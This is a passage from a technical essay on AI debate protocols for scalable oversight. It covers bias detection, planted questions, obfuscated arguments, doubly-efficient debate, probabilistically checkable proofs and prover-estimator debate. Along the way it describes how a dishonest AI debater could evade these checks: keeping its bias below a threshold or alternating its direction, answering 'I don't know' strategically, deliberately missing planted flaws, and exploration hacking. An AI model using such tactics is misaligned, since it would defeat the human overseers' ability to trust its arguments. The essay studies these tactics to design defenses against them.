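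A biased debater can stay below this limit by shifting every report by less than 1/(16*d*), or about 0.04 percentage points, which hardly changes its chance of winning. But the shifts can carry information about something outside the debate, and the amount grows with the number of rounds.

Holland and colleagues therefore let the cross-examiner challenge the average error over the last *W* rounds. Random errors in the estimates partly cancel out, so their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*W*, while a constant bias stays the same size. A persistent bias becomes detectable once it reaches

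1/(*d*√*W*).

With *d* = 150 and a window of 256 rounds, this is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. A window this long can therefore detect biases of the size the original rule let through.

Holland and colleagues proved that, when the claim under debate is true, a debater with unbiased reports wins with probability at least 3/5. A debater with a persistent bias at or above the threshold wins with probability at most 1/150. The 3/5 bound is not higher mainly because the computation is random and may give the right output only two times out of three. Under the proof's assumptions, a challenge almost never makes the judge wrongly rule against an unbiased debater.

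The contradiction is between the debater's reports and the correct values, so the cross-examiner must be able to estimate those values. The judge must estimate them too, separately for every round in the window, before upholding a challenge. For a debate of 1,000 rounds with *d* = 150, the proof has each debater take tens of millions of samples per round, and a judge checking a window of 256 rounds would need more than ten billion. Some of these samples may stand for human judgements. The proof is not optimised to keep these numbers small, but they show how much the method depends on checks that take little effort and can be repeated.

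A dishonest debater can pass this test by keeping its bias below the threshold or by varying the direction of the bias, since upward and downward shifts cancel in the average. The theorem covers only a bias that stays the same. An honest debater could fail the test if the judge's samples were systematically wrong. For example, if human judges tended to underestimate a certain risk, a debater that reported it correctly every time would appear to have a persistent bias.

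Pooling can even show that something is wrong with the list of intervals for RSA-2048. The dishonest debater gives each claim 99.9999%, while the honest debater's estimate is about 99.9%. The difference is tiny per claim, but over all 1,024 it adds up to almost exactly 1, which is the number of false claims in the list. But to uphold a challenge, the judge would need its own estimate for each interval. Sampling would not provide one, because whether an interval contains a factor is a fixed fact that the judge can learn only by searching for the factor.

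## Planted questions that test a debater's claim to know

A dishonest debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of 1,024 intervals doesn't know whether the claim is true for any one of them. The honest debater can't find the interval where it is false, but it may be able to show the judge that its opponent doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a way to do this in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (June 2024). The honest debater makes up a new question of the same kind, whose answer it already knows, and asks it of a copy of its opponent that has not seen the debate.

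At the sports club, the auditor could forge a receipt, mix it with genuine ones, and ask a copy of Owen whether it is genuine. If he says yes, the people at the meeting learn that he will vouch for a false receipt, though they still don't know which of his 400 entries is false.

### What the debaters can and cannot answer

The proposal allows for a debater that knows more than it can easily justify, for example because it relies on a rule of thumb from training. It therefore sorts questions by who can answer them:

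- The judge can answer some questions directly, such as whether a study of caffeine and exam results has an obvious flaw in its method.
- The debaters can answer all of those and some that the judge can't, such as whether a sentence sounds natural in a language the judge doesn't read.
- Neither the judge nor the debaters can answer the rest, so the right reply is "I don't know". One example is whether interval 412 contains a factor of RSA-2048.

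Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that a debater can expand any answer it knows into a longer series of steps that the judge can check. Suppose an argument relies on 1,000 such answers, and each expands into 1,000 steps. Writing everything out would take a million steps. With recursion, the debater lists its 1,000 answers and expands only the one its opponent challenges, which takes about 2,000 steps.

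An obfuscated argument removes this saving because the opponent may have to ask for all 1,000 expansions, which brings the total back to a million steps.

### The rules

The 2024 protocol gives the opponent a second option:

1. One debater writes out its argument, including a "yes" or "no" to every question on which the argument depends.
2. The opponent may challenge one of these answers. The debater expands it, and the debate continues as usual until the judge checks a single step.
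3. Instead, the opponent may make up a planted question, along with private information that makes the answer easy to work out. It puts the question to a fresh copy of the debater, which has no memory of the debate.
4. If the copy answers "yes" or "no", the opponent may continue the debate on the planted question. The debater must then defend what its copy said.
5. If the copy answers "I don't know", the opponent must go back to the original argument and challenge one of the answers there.

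The last rule protects honest debaters. If a debater lost for saying "I don't know", a dishonest opponent could beat anyone by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors.

### A factor the honest debater has hidden

In the debate about RSA-2048, the honest debater secretly chooses two 309-digit primes and multiplies them to get a new 617-digit number. The debater then divides the range below that number's square root into 1,024 intervals, notes which one contains the smaller prime, and asks a fresh copy of its opponent whether that interval contains a factor.

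If the copy says "no", the honest debater continues debating this question. The dishonest debater has to defend the denial by splitting the interval into smaller ranges, and the honest debater now knows which range to challenge at every split. As a small example, suppose the secret primes are 101 and 113, whose product is 11,413. If the copy denies that 11,413 has a factor between 100 and 106, the dispute narrows to 101, and the judge divides 11,413 by 101 and gets exactly 113.

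If the copy says "yes", it is right, but it may have guessed. The honest debater can plant several questions in which only half of the intervals contain a factor. A copy that guesses at random then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten questions right. The honest debater could also ask for the factor itself. A copy that can name it knows how to factor such numbers, so the honest debater, which has the same abilities, could have found the false claim about RSA-2048 directly.

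If the copy says "I don't know", it has told the truth, and the honest debater is back where it started.

Even when the copy gives a false answer, the judge learns only that this debater denies the existence of factors it cannot rule out. The answer doesn't show whether RSA-2048 has factors, or where they are. The debater loses for such denials under the rules, so training should discourage the habit. A debater without the habit could not write the list of 1,024 denials.

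### Two conditions for a fair test

The method works only if the honest debater can produce questions that are too hard for its opponent but that it can answer itself. The opponent must also be unable to tell these questions from the ones that come up in real debates. Otherwise it could say "I don't know" to every planted question and keep bluffing about the real ones.

Factoring meets the first condition because multiplying primes is easy. It meets the second only if the honest debater chooses its primes in the same way as whoever made the real number. The primes 101 and 113 would be a poor choice because they are close together. Their product, 11,413, is just below a perfect square and equals 107² − 6², or (107 − 6) × (107 + 6). A copy that looks for a difference of squares finds the factors quickly and can guess that somebody planted the question.

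RSA-2048 is a poor subject for this test because it is famous. A fresh copy might recognise its digits, and would certainly notice that the planted number was different. A debater could learn to deny that RSA-2048 has factors and to say "I don't know" about every other number of that length. The test works better when the debated number is one of many that the debater has never seen.

The honest debater must also keep its primes secret. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving said that debate needs the challenger to know what its opponent knows, for example through access to its opponent's thoughts or context. Planted questions are compatible with that, as long as the opponent can't read the challenger's thoughts. Letting each debater read the other's activations, as suggested in 2018, would reveal the answers.

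### Puzzles that resist planting

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, say 256 bits, called a hash. Computing the hash is easy, but finding a text with a particular hash takes so many attempts that nobody can do it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a "proof-of-work" puzzle as a counterexample. The solver receives a string *x* and must find another string *w* so that the hash of the two together meets a fixed target, such as 256 zeros.

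A dishonest debater could use this puzzle much as it uses factoring. If *w* can be up to 264 bits long, there are more than 256 times as many candidates as possible hashes, so a solution almost certainly exists, assuming the hash behaves like a random function. The dishonest debater can take the candidates one range at a time and deny that each range contains a solution. The honest debater can't plant a question of this kind, because it would need a pair of strings whose hash is all zeros, and finding even one such pair would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

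Planting becomes easy if each puzzle comes with its own target *y*, and the solver must find a *w* for which the hash of *x* and *w* equals *y*. The honest debater picks *x* and *w* at random and hashes them to get *y*. This takes one calculation, and nobody who lacks *w* can tell *y* from a random string.

Unlike the first puzzle, the second lets the planter choose the target after choosing the solution. This freedom also helps with other hard problems. For example, to plant a group of mutual friends in a large social network, the planter picks the group first and then adds the missing friendships.

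However, the way a puzzle is planted can reveal the solution. In one kind of puzzle, the solver must find values that meet every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A planter can choose secret values first and then write only conditions that they meet. Any three variables allow eight such conditions, and the secret values break exactly one. In the remaining seven, each variable appears with its secret value four times, or about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the conditions were written without a solution in mind. If a variable appears in 1,000 conditions, about 571 will show its secret value, so a copy could find the solution by counting. To prevent this, the planter would need to choose the conditions more carefully.

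### Short routes and long routes

Many questions ask whether something exists that passes a test. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered assuming that, for every such question that may come up in a debate, the question with the test reversed is equally likely to come up. This assumption would make planting possible for a very wide range of questions.

For example, take a map of towns and roads and the question "Is there a route from one given town to another that uses at most five roads and visits no town twice?" The test is whether a route uses at most five roads. To plant a question, the honest debater picks any route between the two towns that visits no town twice and counts its roads. If it has five or fewer, the debater asks the original question. If it has more, the debater asks the same question with "more than five" in place of "at most five". Either way, the answer is yes, and the debater's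 route proves it.

But the two questions differ greatly in difficulty. A computer can find the shortest route on a large map almost instantly. Finding a route longer than a given limit is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An honest debater that correctly answers every question about short routes would still have to say "I don't know" to many questions about long ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving rejected the assumption because it would require debaters to solve problems that no realistic system can solve.

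The example also shows why a question's wording is a poor guide to its difficulty. The two questions differ by a couple of words, and a judge who knew nothing about algorithms would probably think they were equally hard.

### When the copy says "I don't know"

One reader of the 2024 proposal asked why the copy couldn't answer "I don't know". Even with no memory of the debate, the copy would notice that it didn't know the factors of the new number. If the debater knew the factors of the number under debate, perhaps because it had made that number itself, it could behave differently for the two numbers.

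According to the reply, one would have to show that the planted and real questions are related in difficulty. Repeated answers of "I don't know" would then be evidence that the debater couldn't reliably answer the real question either. The reply conceded that nobody on the team knew how to formalize this similarity usefully, so they could not make the protocol work.

Mathematicians can prove such a link for a few problems. One is the discrete logarithm: given a prime *p*, a base *g* and a number *y*, find the exponent *x* for which *g* to the power *x* leaves remainder *y* when divided by *p*. Someone who can solve this for randomly chosen *y* can solve it for any particular *y* by multiplying *y* by *g* to a random power *r*, solving the resulting random problem, and subtracting *r* from the answer. No similar argument is known for factoring different numbers, let alone for questions about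 medicine or law. Even with discrete logarithms, a debater might know one answer without being able to find others, for example because they chose *x* first and computed *y* from it.

The published rules set no penalty for answering "I don't know", so a dishonest debater can write "no" throughout its argument while its fresh copies admit ignorance. The honest debater might counter this by also asking fresh copies some of the real questions. If a copy says "I don't know" about an interval that the dishonest debater called empty in its argument, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

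Suppose the honest debater asks one copy a real question, to which the argument answers "no", and another copy a planted question whose true answer is "yes". If the copies can't tell which is which, both say "no" with the same probability, *s*. A "no" is the only answer to the real question that agrees with the argument, and it is also the one false answer to the planted question. The debater therefore gets through both questions with probability

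*s*(1 − *s*),

which is never more than 1/4. After five independent pairs, its chance of getting through is at most 1 in 1,024. A debater that really knows the answer to the real question says "no" to it every time, and can still say "I don't know" to the planted one.

This would avoid having to prove that the two questions are equally hard, but it would rely even more on the copies being unable to tell the questions apart. The dishonest debater could also say it found the answer during the debate, after more work than the fresh copy had time for, so the operator would have to give the copy the same amount of time. Both conditions may be hard to ensure in ordinary subjects. An examiner could insert an error into a medical study and ask a copy to find it, but deliberate errors may look different from the mistakes researchers make by accident.

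### Work since 2024

The 2024 proposal called for clearer definitions of the problems that allow planting, and for natural examples of hard subproblems that don't. It also suggested that a model's training data might help, because planted questions could be modeled on the questions already in it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then turned to prover-estimator debate, in which one debater estimates the probability of each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. They define a debater as knowing the answers in an argument if a single strategy available to it answers every question in the tree correctly, for all but a small share of the problems that come up. Their guarantee for honest arguments assumes this knowledge, but their guarantee against false arguments does not, so nobody has to test whether the debater knows the answers.

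*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites the 2024 proposal but does not list planted questions among its open problems. It does list a related problem, exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answer so that training won't reinforce it. A copy that says "I don't know" when it does know would be doing something similar.

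Li and colleagues leave open whether a debater could exploit its opponent's computational limits, which is the aim of planted questions. Their lower bound relies on a dishonest debater answering exactly as it would if its claim were true. A debater with limited computation may be unable to do this if some questions require knowledge it doesn't have.

In a comment on the 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes still hoped for a protocol that could test whether debaters would easily identify which branch of an argument contained a flaw, if there was one. They would not find it easily in the list of intervals, but they probably would in the honest proof that RSA-2048 is composite, because their mathematical concepts let them judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct.

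Planted flaws might test whether a critic is telling the truth when it says it doesn't know where a mistake is. Someone could make one lemma in the proof false, then ask a fresh copy of the critic which half contains the mistake. If the critic's copies reliably found planted mistakes but the critic could find none in the original proof, the judge would have good reason to trust the proof. But a dishonest critic could train itself to miss planted mistakes on purpose, and the judge would then have to decide whether "I don't know" was true.

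## Arguments short enough or flawed enough for questioning to work

If neither debater can find the flaw, the judge can still look for it at random. Suppose an argument has *N* steps, *k* of them are false, and the judge checks *m* steps at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so the chance of hitting at least one false step is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ᵐ.

If one step in a million is false, 1,000 random checks have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the argument has ten thousand steps or a billion. When there is only one flaw, random checking saves the judge almost no work, because a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the steps.

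Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if random search would expose its flaws. The argument must therefore be either small enough for the search to find a single flaw or robust, meaning that it would take many flaws to make it fail.

The later conference version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on doubly-efficient debate illustrates robustness with two statistics. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and 60% say yes. A debater who claims that most said no must misreport more than 1,000 answers, and a judge who phones 30 people at random has about a 96% chance of reaching someone whose answer was misreported. But if the debate is about whether the number of yeses is odd or even, the debater can change the result by misreporting one answer, and 30 calls have only a 0.3% chance of reaching that person.

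Few people need to know whether a count is odd or even, but a single error can do as much damage in many useful documents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention laws and contracts in which misplaced commas cost governments and companies millions of dollars. A lawyer who reads 100 random sentences of a 2,000-sentence contract has a 5% chance of reading the one with the misplaced comma. A dishonest debater that can choose its argument will prefer a fragile one, since the formal logic recipe needs only one false leaf.

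Random checking also requires a judge who rarely makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true steps, 300 checks of a sound argument will produce at least one rejection about 95% of the time, so the judge has to compare rejection rates. In 3,000 checks, a sound argument would produce about 30 rejections and an argument with 1% false steps about 60. That difference is enough to tell them apart, but the checking takes ten times as much work.

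### Writing the whole argument down

One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that each debater write out a detailed argument before the debate, in language the judge understands. The debaters would read each other's arguments and could quote short passages from them. The honest debater could then show the judge a contradiction or an unsupported statement. If it said a passage lacked support, its opponent would have to reply with the sentences that supported the passage.

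Barnes answered that this works and is close to how debates would probably run in practice. But it works only if the argument is short enough for the debaters to write down.

In the debate about RSA-2048, this rule defeats the dishonest debater. A judge can't check "there is no factor in interval 412" directly, so the debater has to write out the support for it, for example by dividing the number by every prime in the interval. Doing this for all 1,024 intervals would take more than 10³⁰⁵ divisions. The honest debater doesn't need to know where the factor is, because it can quote any of the claims and none has support. The honest debater's own argument is a short proof that the primality test works and a run of the test, which takes about 2,000 squarings of 617-digit numbers.

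Barnes and Christiano noted that once both arguments exist in full, the operator may not need an elaborate debate. A model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step of both.

The limit on length is the reason they said that debaters with polynomial computing time can reach only MA. The letters stand for Merlin, a wizard who supplies a proof, and Arthur, a king with limited time who tosses coins and checks it. To see where the limit comes from, suppose that some set of debate rules works for debaters with polynomial time. A debater can then defend any true "yes", and an honest opponent can refute any false one without secret information of its own. Arthur can use these rules to check a "yes" by himself:

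1. Merlin gives Arthur the program of the debater that argues "yes", together with whatever stored knowledge it uses on this question. Since the program runs in polynomial time, it can use only a polynomial amount of knowledge.
2. Arthur runs the program against the honest opponent and applies the judge's rules.
3. If the true answer is "yes", Merlin can supply a program that will probably win. If it is "no", the honest opponent will probably beat any program Merlin supplies.

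The program therefore serves as a short proof, and the question is in MA. Allowing frozen copies doesn't take it beyond MA, because Arthur can save the program's state at any point and question as many copies as the rules allow. Frozen copies extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP only for debaters with unlimited computation.

### One debater writes and the other points

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote rules for debating arguments that a debater can write in full, and proved how much work the rules require. They called the method doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computation.

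The debate is about the result of a program that everyone knows in advance. The program can be a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps may ask for a human judgement. The rules are short:

1. One debater writes a transcript, which records the result of every step.
2. The other debater names one step that it says is wrong and lists the earlier entries on which that step depends.
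3. The judge reads those entries and checks that step, asking a person if the step calls for a human judgement.

Let *T* be the number of steps in the program, *S* the amount of memory it uses, and *l* the length of a question to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved one theorem for debates with cross-examination and another for debates without it. In both, the honest debater always wins if human judgements are consistent. Leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

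| | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | a fixed number |
| With cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | a fixed number |

Without cross-examination, the debaters keep halving the computation, as in the debate about the Turing machine, and the judge has to read a full copy of the memory at every split. For a program with a trillion steps and a billion bits of memory, the judge reads about 40 billion bits. With cross-examination and questions of 1,000 bits, the judge reads about 40,000 bits.

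*Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits the judge reads. It treats the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a faulty gate. In a circuit with a million gates, naming one takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the gate's claimed output and two inputs, for a total of 23. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20 bits under any rules. A judge who tosses coins and may err a third of the time still needs at least 17.

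Most of the bits the judge reads therefore identify the faulty gate. If one gate were wrong and the opponent named a gate at random, the judge would still read 23 bits but would see the faulty gate only one time in a million.

### Why the honest debater can name the step

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater has enough time to run the program. It then compares its transcript with its opponent's, line by line. If the opponent's transcript ends in the wrong answer, the two must differ somewhere. The opponent's first differing line is a false step, because it depends only on earlier lines, which are the same in both.

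The dishonest debater also can't obfuscate by choosing its own subclaims, because the program contains only steps that the honest debater can carry out. Unlimited computation doesn't help it, because it still has to submit a transcript that the honest debater can reproduce.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the rules to questions where a debater has to propose a solution first. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. One debater writes a plan for reviewing the published studies, justifies each part, and carries it out. The plan might exclude studies with clearly flawed methods and include only randomized trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks. The program now has two instructions, to check that every part of the plan is clearly justified and then to carry it out. The dishonest debater can choose a bad plan, but it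 has to write out its full justification, and its opponent has time to check every line.

People may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the debater states a probability instead of "yes" or "no". Suppose a debater leaves out a study and says three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other debater objects, the judge asks many people whether the study has a clear flaw. The first debater wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

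For judgements that vary in this way, the theorem guarantees the honest debater at least a 3/5 chance of winning, the same bound that Holland and colleagues kept in their later version. The number of questions to people still doesn't grow with the length of the program, but it grows with the square of *K*, a measure of how much small errors in the judgements can change the result. Even with *K* = 1, the judge in the proof takes about 20 million samples of the disputed step. If *K* is as large as the square root of *T*, the method no longer reduces the number of questions, so the theorem is useful only for fairly robust computations.

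The theorems also assume that the honest debater can accurately predict how people would answer any question that comes up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may assume too much. To identify Owen's false receipt, for example, the auditor would have to predict what each supplier would say if she phoned. A debater that can make such predictions can find the flaw, but many obfuscated arguments depend on facts that neither debater can predict.

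After training, the operator would run the debates without consulting people. The first debater's answer would stand unless the second pointed to a flaw. This is safe only if training has made the second debater good at finding flaws and willing to report them.

### What independent copies add

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination as letting the debaters and the judge question independent copies of either debater. Their definition also lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript, and the theorem for consistent human judgements relies mainly on this selective reading. The published rules don't tell anyone to question a copy, because once the debater has saved the full transcript, it can't change an entry after seeing which step its opponent names.

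The judge could question copies instead of consulting a saved transcript, asking one copy for the result of step 70,000 and others for the entries on which that step depends. The operator would not have to store a long file, but the honest debater would still have to find the faulty step.

When human judgements vary, copies of the debaters can also make random choices that neither debater can control. If a debater says that a result should be 1 with probability 0.75, a copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1 to draw the actual result. The debaters add the two numbers and drop anything before the decimal point. If this leaves at most 0.75, the result is 1, and otherwise it is 0. For example, 0.62 and 0.90 add up to 1.52, which leaves 0.52, so the result is 1.

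If a debater received 0.90 before choosing its own number, it could answer 0.95 and force the result to be 0. A copy that hasn't received the other number can't do this. As long as one of the two numbers is random, the outcome is random. An outside source of random numbers works just as well, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used one in their computer-checked version of the proof.

### Spreading one flaw over the whole proof

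The error-correcting code in the test by Guan and colleagues made a single false step visible almost everywhere in the record. Similarly, *Probabilistically checkable proofs* (Sudan, 2009) explains that random consistency checks can reveal errors in a written proof if its writer chooses the format carefully.

The main idea is to replace logic with arithmetic. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and step *i* says that *c*ᵢ is true exactly when *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are both true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the step is correct when *c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ = 0. A checker who reads one random step has a 0.1% chance of finding a single false one. The following procedure does much better:

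1. The author finds a polynomial *A*(*x*) that passes through all the *a* values, so that *A*(1) = *a*₁, *A*(2) = *a*₂, and so on up to *A*(1,000). It does the same for *b* and *c*. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p* of about a million, so *x* can take about a million values, although only the first 1,000 correspond to steps.
2. If every step is correct, *C*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)*B*(*x*) is zero at each *x* from 1 to 1,000. It is therefore a multiple of *Z*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − 1,000). The author works out the other factor, *Q*(*x*), and writes down the values of *A*, *B*, *C* and *Q* for every *x*.
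3. The checker picks a random *x*, reads the four values there, and tests whether *C*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)*B*(*x*) = *Z*(*x*)*Q*(*x*).

If step 412 is false, the left side isn't zero at *x* = 412 but the right side is, so the two sides are different polynomials. Neither contains a power of *x* higher than 1,998, so they can agree at no more than 1,998 points. That is about 0.2% of the million possible values of *x*, so one test exposes the flaw about 99.8% of the time.

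One step in 1,000 was wrong in the original argument, but almost every point fails the test in the new format. The checker can therefore reject the argument without knowing which step is false.

A complete system also has to test whether the author's tables come from polynomials of limited degree and whether a value that appears in several steps is the same each time. The author must fix all the values before it learns which *x* the checker will pick. Frozen copies could ensure this, as rewinding did for Guan and colleagues.

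*Probabilistic Verification of Proofs*, also by Sudan, states the strongest form of the result, the PCP theorem. Every true statement has a proof that the checker always accepts, and every supposed proof of a false statement fails with a probability that doesn't depend on its length. The checker reads only a fixed number of bits, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that three can be enough. If each test caught a false proof half the time, all ten of ten tests would miss it about once in a thousand.

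The method reduces the work of checking, but the author still has to go through the whole argument to put it into this format.

### Steps that rest on human judgement

The polynomial test works because "*a* and *b* are both true" can be written as the product *ab*. This product has a value for any numbers *a* and *b*, even those that don't stand for true or false, so the polynomials continue past the 1,000 real steps.

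Human judgement has no such formula. A person can say whether each of studies 7 and 8 has a clear flaw. But on a straight line through the two studies, the point at *x* = 4 would be "four times study 7 minus three times study 8", and nobody can say whether that has a clear flaw. Theorists use the term "black box", or "oracle", for something that answers questions but can't be inspected and turned into a formula.

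The author could instead write down a claimed judgement for each study and draw a polynomial through those claims. But a misreported judgement could then pass every test, just as a false outside fact could pass Guan and colleagues' consistency checks.

No cleverer format can solve this problem in general. *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) proves several results of this kind for computations that query an oracle. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that, with an oracle whose answers are random but fixed, the number of questions the checker must ask the oracle grows in proportion to *t* for some computations of *t* steps. For some problems where the author also supplies a solution, the length of the proof must grow in proportion to *t*. These limits apply even if the checker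 can question the author repeatedly, and even if a dishonest author can ask the oracle only a limited number of questions.

The proofs build on earlier work that compared two oracles differing in a single random place. A checker who asks only a few questions will probably not notice the difference, just as such a checker would probably miss the one leaf that Li and colleagues changed in an argument tree.

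Human judgements are less arbitrary than the answers of a random oracle. For example, if studies with small samples nearly always have other weaknesses, a checker might learn something about one study from another. The theorems don't rule out methods that use such patterns, but anyone using them would need evidence that the patterns hold for the question under debate.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the need for a formula by adding an opponent. The honest debater has to name the one misreported judgement among a million, and the judge then has to ask people about only that one. The polynomial test doesn't need anyone to find the flaw, but it works only for steps with a formula. Neither method works on an obfuscated argument that depends on human judgements.

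### Questions with no short argument

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that breaking an AI system's reasoning into steps a person could judge should make it only polynomially longer. This argument assumes that human judgement is a computation and relies on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. It responds to the objection that an AI system could reach some conclusions by reasoning that nobody can break down into such steps.

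A polynomial increase can still be far too large. If the number of steps is squared, a billion steps become 10¹⁸. A debater that wrote a million steps per second would need more than 30,000 years to write them out.

Rules of thumb learned in training may have no short justification, since a full one might have to go through all of the training data. One reader gave the example of a model that learns to translate by training on a collection of texts in a single language, and might translate a sentence correctly with no dictionary or grammar to cite.

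Other questions have too many possibilities to write out. Suppose a strong chess program reports that White can force a win within 30 moves. If Black has about 30 possible replies each time, a complete proof has to cover about 2 × 10⁴⁴ lines of play. The program may be right because it recognises the kind of position, but it can't write out the proof, and an opponent can't search all those lines for a mistake.

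Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument short or robust enough to check. They saw two ways to supervise systems that make such decisions. Researchers could identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without requiring it to argue for each answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether any debate rules can keep the honest debater's work manageable when nobody can write out the full argument. They listed obfuscated arguments as future work in their slides for a 2024 conference.

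## What frozen copies do in prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, after the attempt with planted questions stalled, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, a different set of rules for arguments that nobody can write out in full. One debater, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and never has to say where the flaw is. In July 2026, they corrected an error in the method's main theorem.

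Brown-Cohen and Irving compare the estimator to someone reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure the program has bugs without being able to point to one.

### One round

The prover first answers the question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is "yes". Each round then has five steps:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
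2. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A rule that everyone has accepted in advance determines how they settle the claim, for example that all of them must be true, or that most must be.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the result into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low", it gains the verdict minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it gains the earlier probability minus the verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
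5. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round, and the estimator's probability for it carries over.

Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 90% probability, and the prover said this was too high. The prover then splits the claim into three subclaims that must all be true, and the estimator gives each of them 90% and treats them as independent. These estimates imply a probability of only 73% for the original claim, so the prover gains 0.17 on average. If the estimator had given each subclaim about 96.5%, its estimates would have been consistent and the prover would have gained nothing on average. Later rounds count for more, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the random draw.

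### One false subclaim among *q*

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1 in 10 chance of being false (1/*q* for *q* subclaims). It also states that exactly one is false, so its probability that the whole claim is true stays at 0%.

The prover now has to pick a subclaim and say in which direction 90% is wrong. Suppose it picks the seventh and says "too low", and the judge can check that subclaim directly. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise it loses 0.9. Its average gain is

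0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. If the prover splits the seventh subclaim into ten more in the same way, the estimator gives each of those a 1 in 100 chance of being false. Under the older rules, 1/*q*² was the honest debater's chance of still being on the right path after two random choices, but here it is the most the honest debater loses when the path misses the flaw.

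Prover-estimator debate moves the burden of locating an error from the honest debater to the dishonest one. In the debates of 2020, the honest debater knew that the argument was false somewhere and needed to say where. As estimator, it can express that knowledge as probabilities, and the prover gains only if it knows more than the estimator. At the sports club, the auditor would give each of Owen's 400 entries a 399 in 400 chance of being genuine. Owen would have to name an entry that she has misjudged, and he knows no more about them than she does. The same is true of a prover who claims, for each interval in turn, that it contains no factor of RSA-2048.

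The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches one sampled using the estimator's first probability. An honest prover can count on this reward, while a prover with an obfuscated argument can expect almost none of it if the estimator gives its wrong answer a probability near zero. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument to force a draw under earlier rules, and the new rules are meant to make that debater lose.

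Ruth, who invented the receipt for folding chairs, could do much better than Owen. If the auditor gave that receipt a probability of 399 in 400 as well, Ruth could pick it, say "too high", and gain almost a full point when the meeting found no chairs. She would gain points by exposing her own lie, and could score more with a false total than with a true one. The theorem therefore assumes that the estimator can draw on whatever the prover knows. Irving said this assumption would fail if the prover were a much stronger model.

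The proof that a good estimator exists uses a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. If a test built from the prover's own abilities can tell the estimates from the truth, the procedure adjusts the estimates, and it repeats this until no such test is left. With ten subclaims and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes at most about 92 million adjustments. Nobody can run the procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows only that a suitable estimator exists, and training would have to find it. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate at the UK's AI Security Institute, said in the discussion under the 2025 post that this result might be too weak to matter in practice.

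### A question without context

By the last round, the claim is small enough for a person to judge, but it may concern a proof that nobody has written out. The claim might be, for example, that entry 4,118 of the proof follows from entry 4,117. The prover has to supply these entries, and by then it knows the estimator's probability and can choose which direction to bet. If the estimator gave 99.9%, the prover could say "too high", supply a nonsensical entry and gain 0.999 when the judge rejected it. The estimator would lose for failing to predict an entry that the prover had just made up.

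The operator therefore asks the prover for each entry "with no other debate context", which in effect puts the question to a frozen copy. The copy is given the original question and the number of the entry, but not the path the debate took or which answer would be rewarded. It gives the same entry whatever happened in the debate, so the entries it would give form one fixed proof, and the estimator's probability is a prediction about that proof. Barnes and colleagues used the same kind of question when they asked for bit *i* of the Turing machine's state at time *k*.

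This is the only part of cross-examination left in the protocol. The final claim determines which entries the operator requests, so the estimator needs no skill at questioning.

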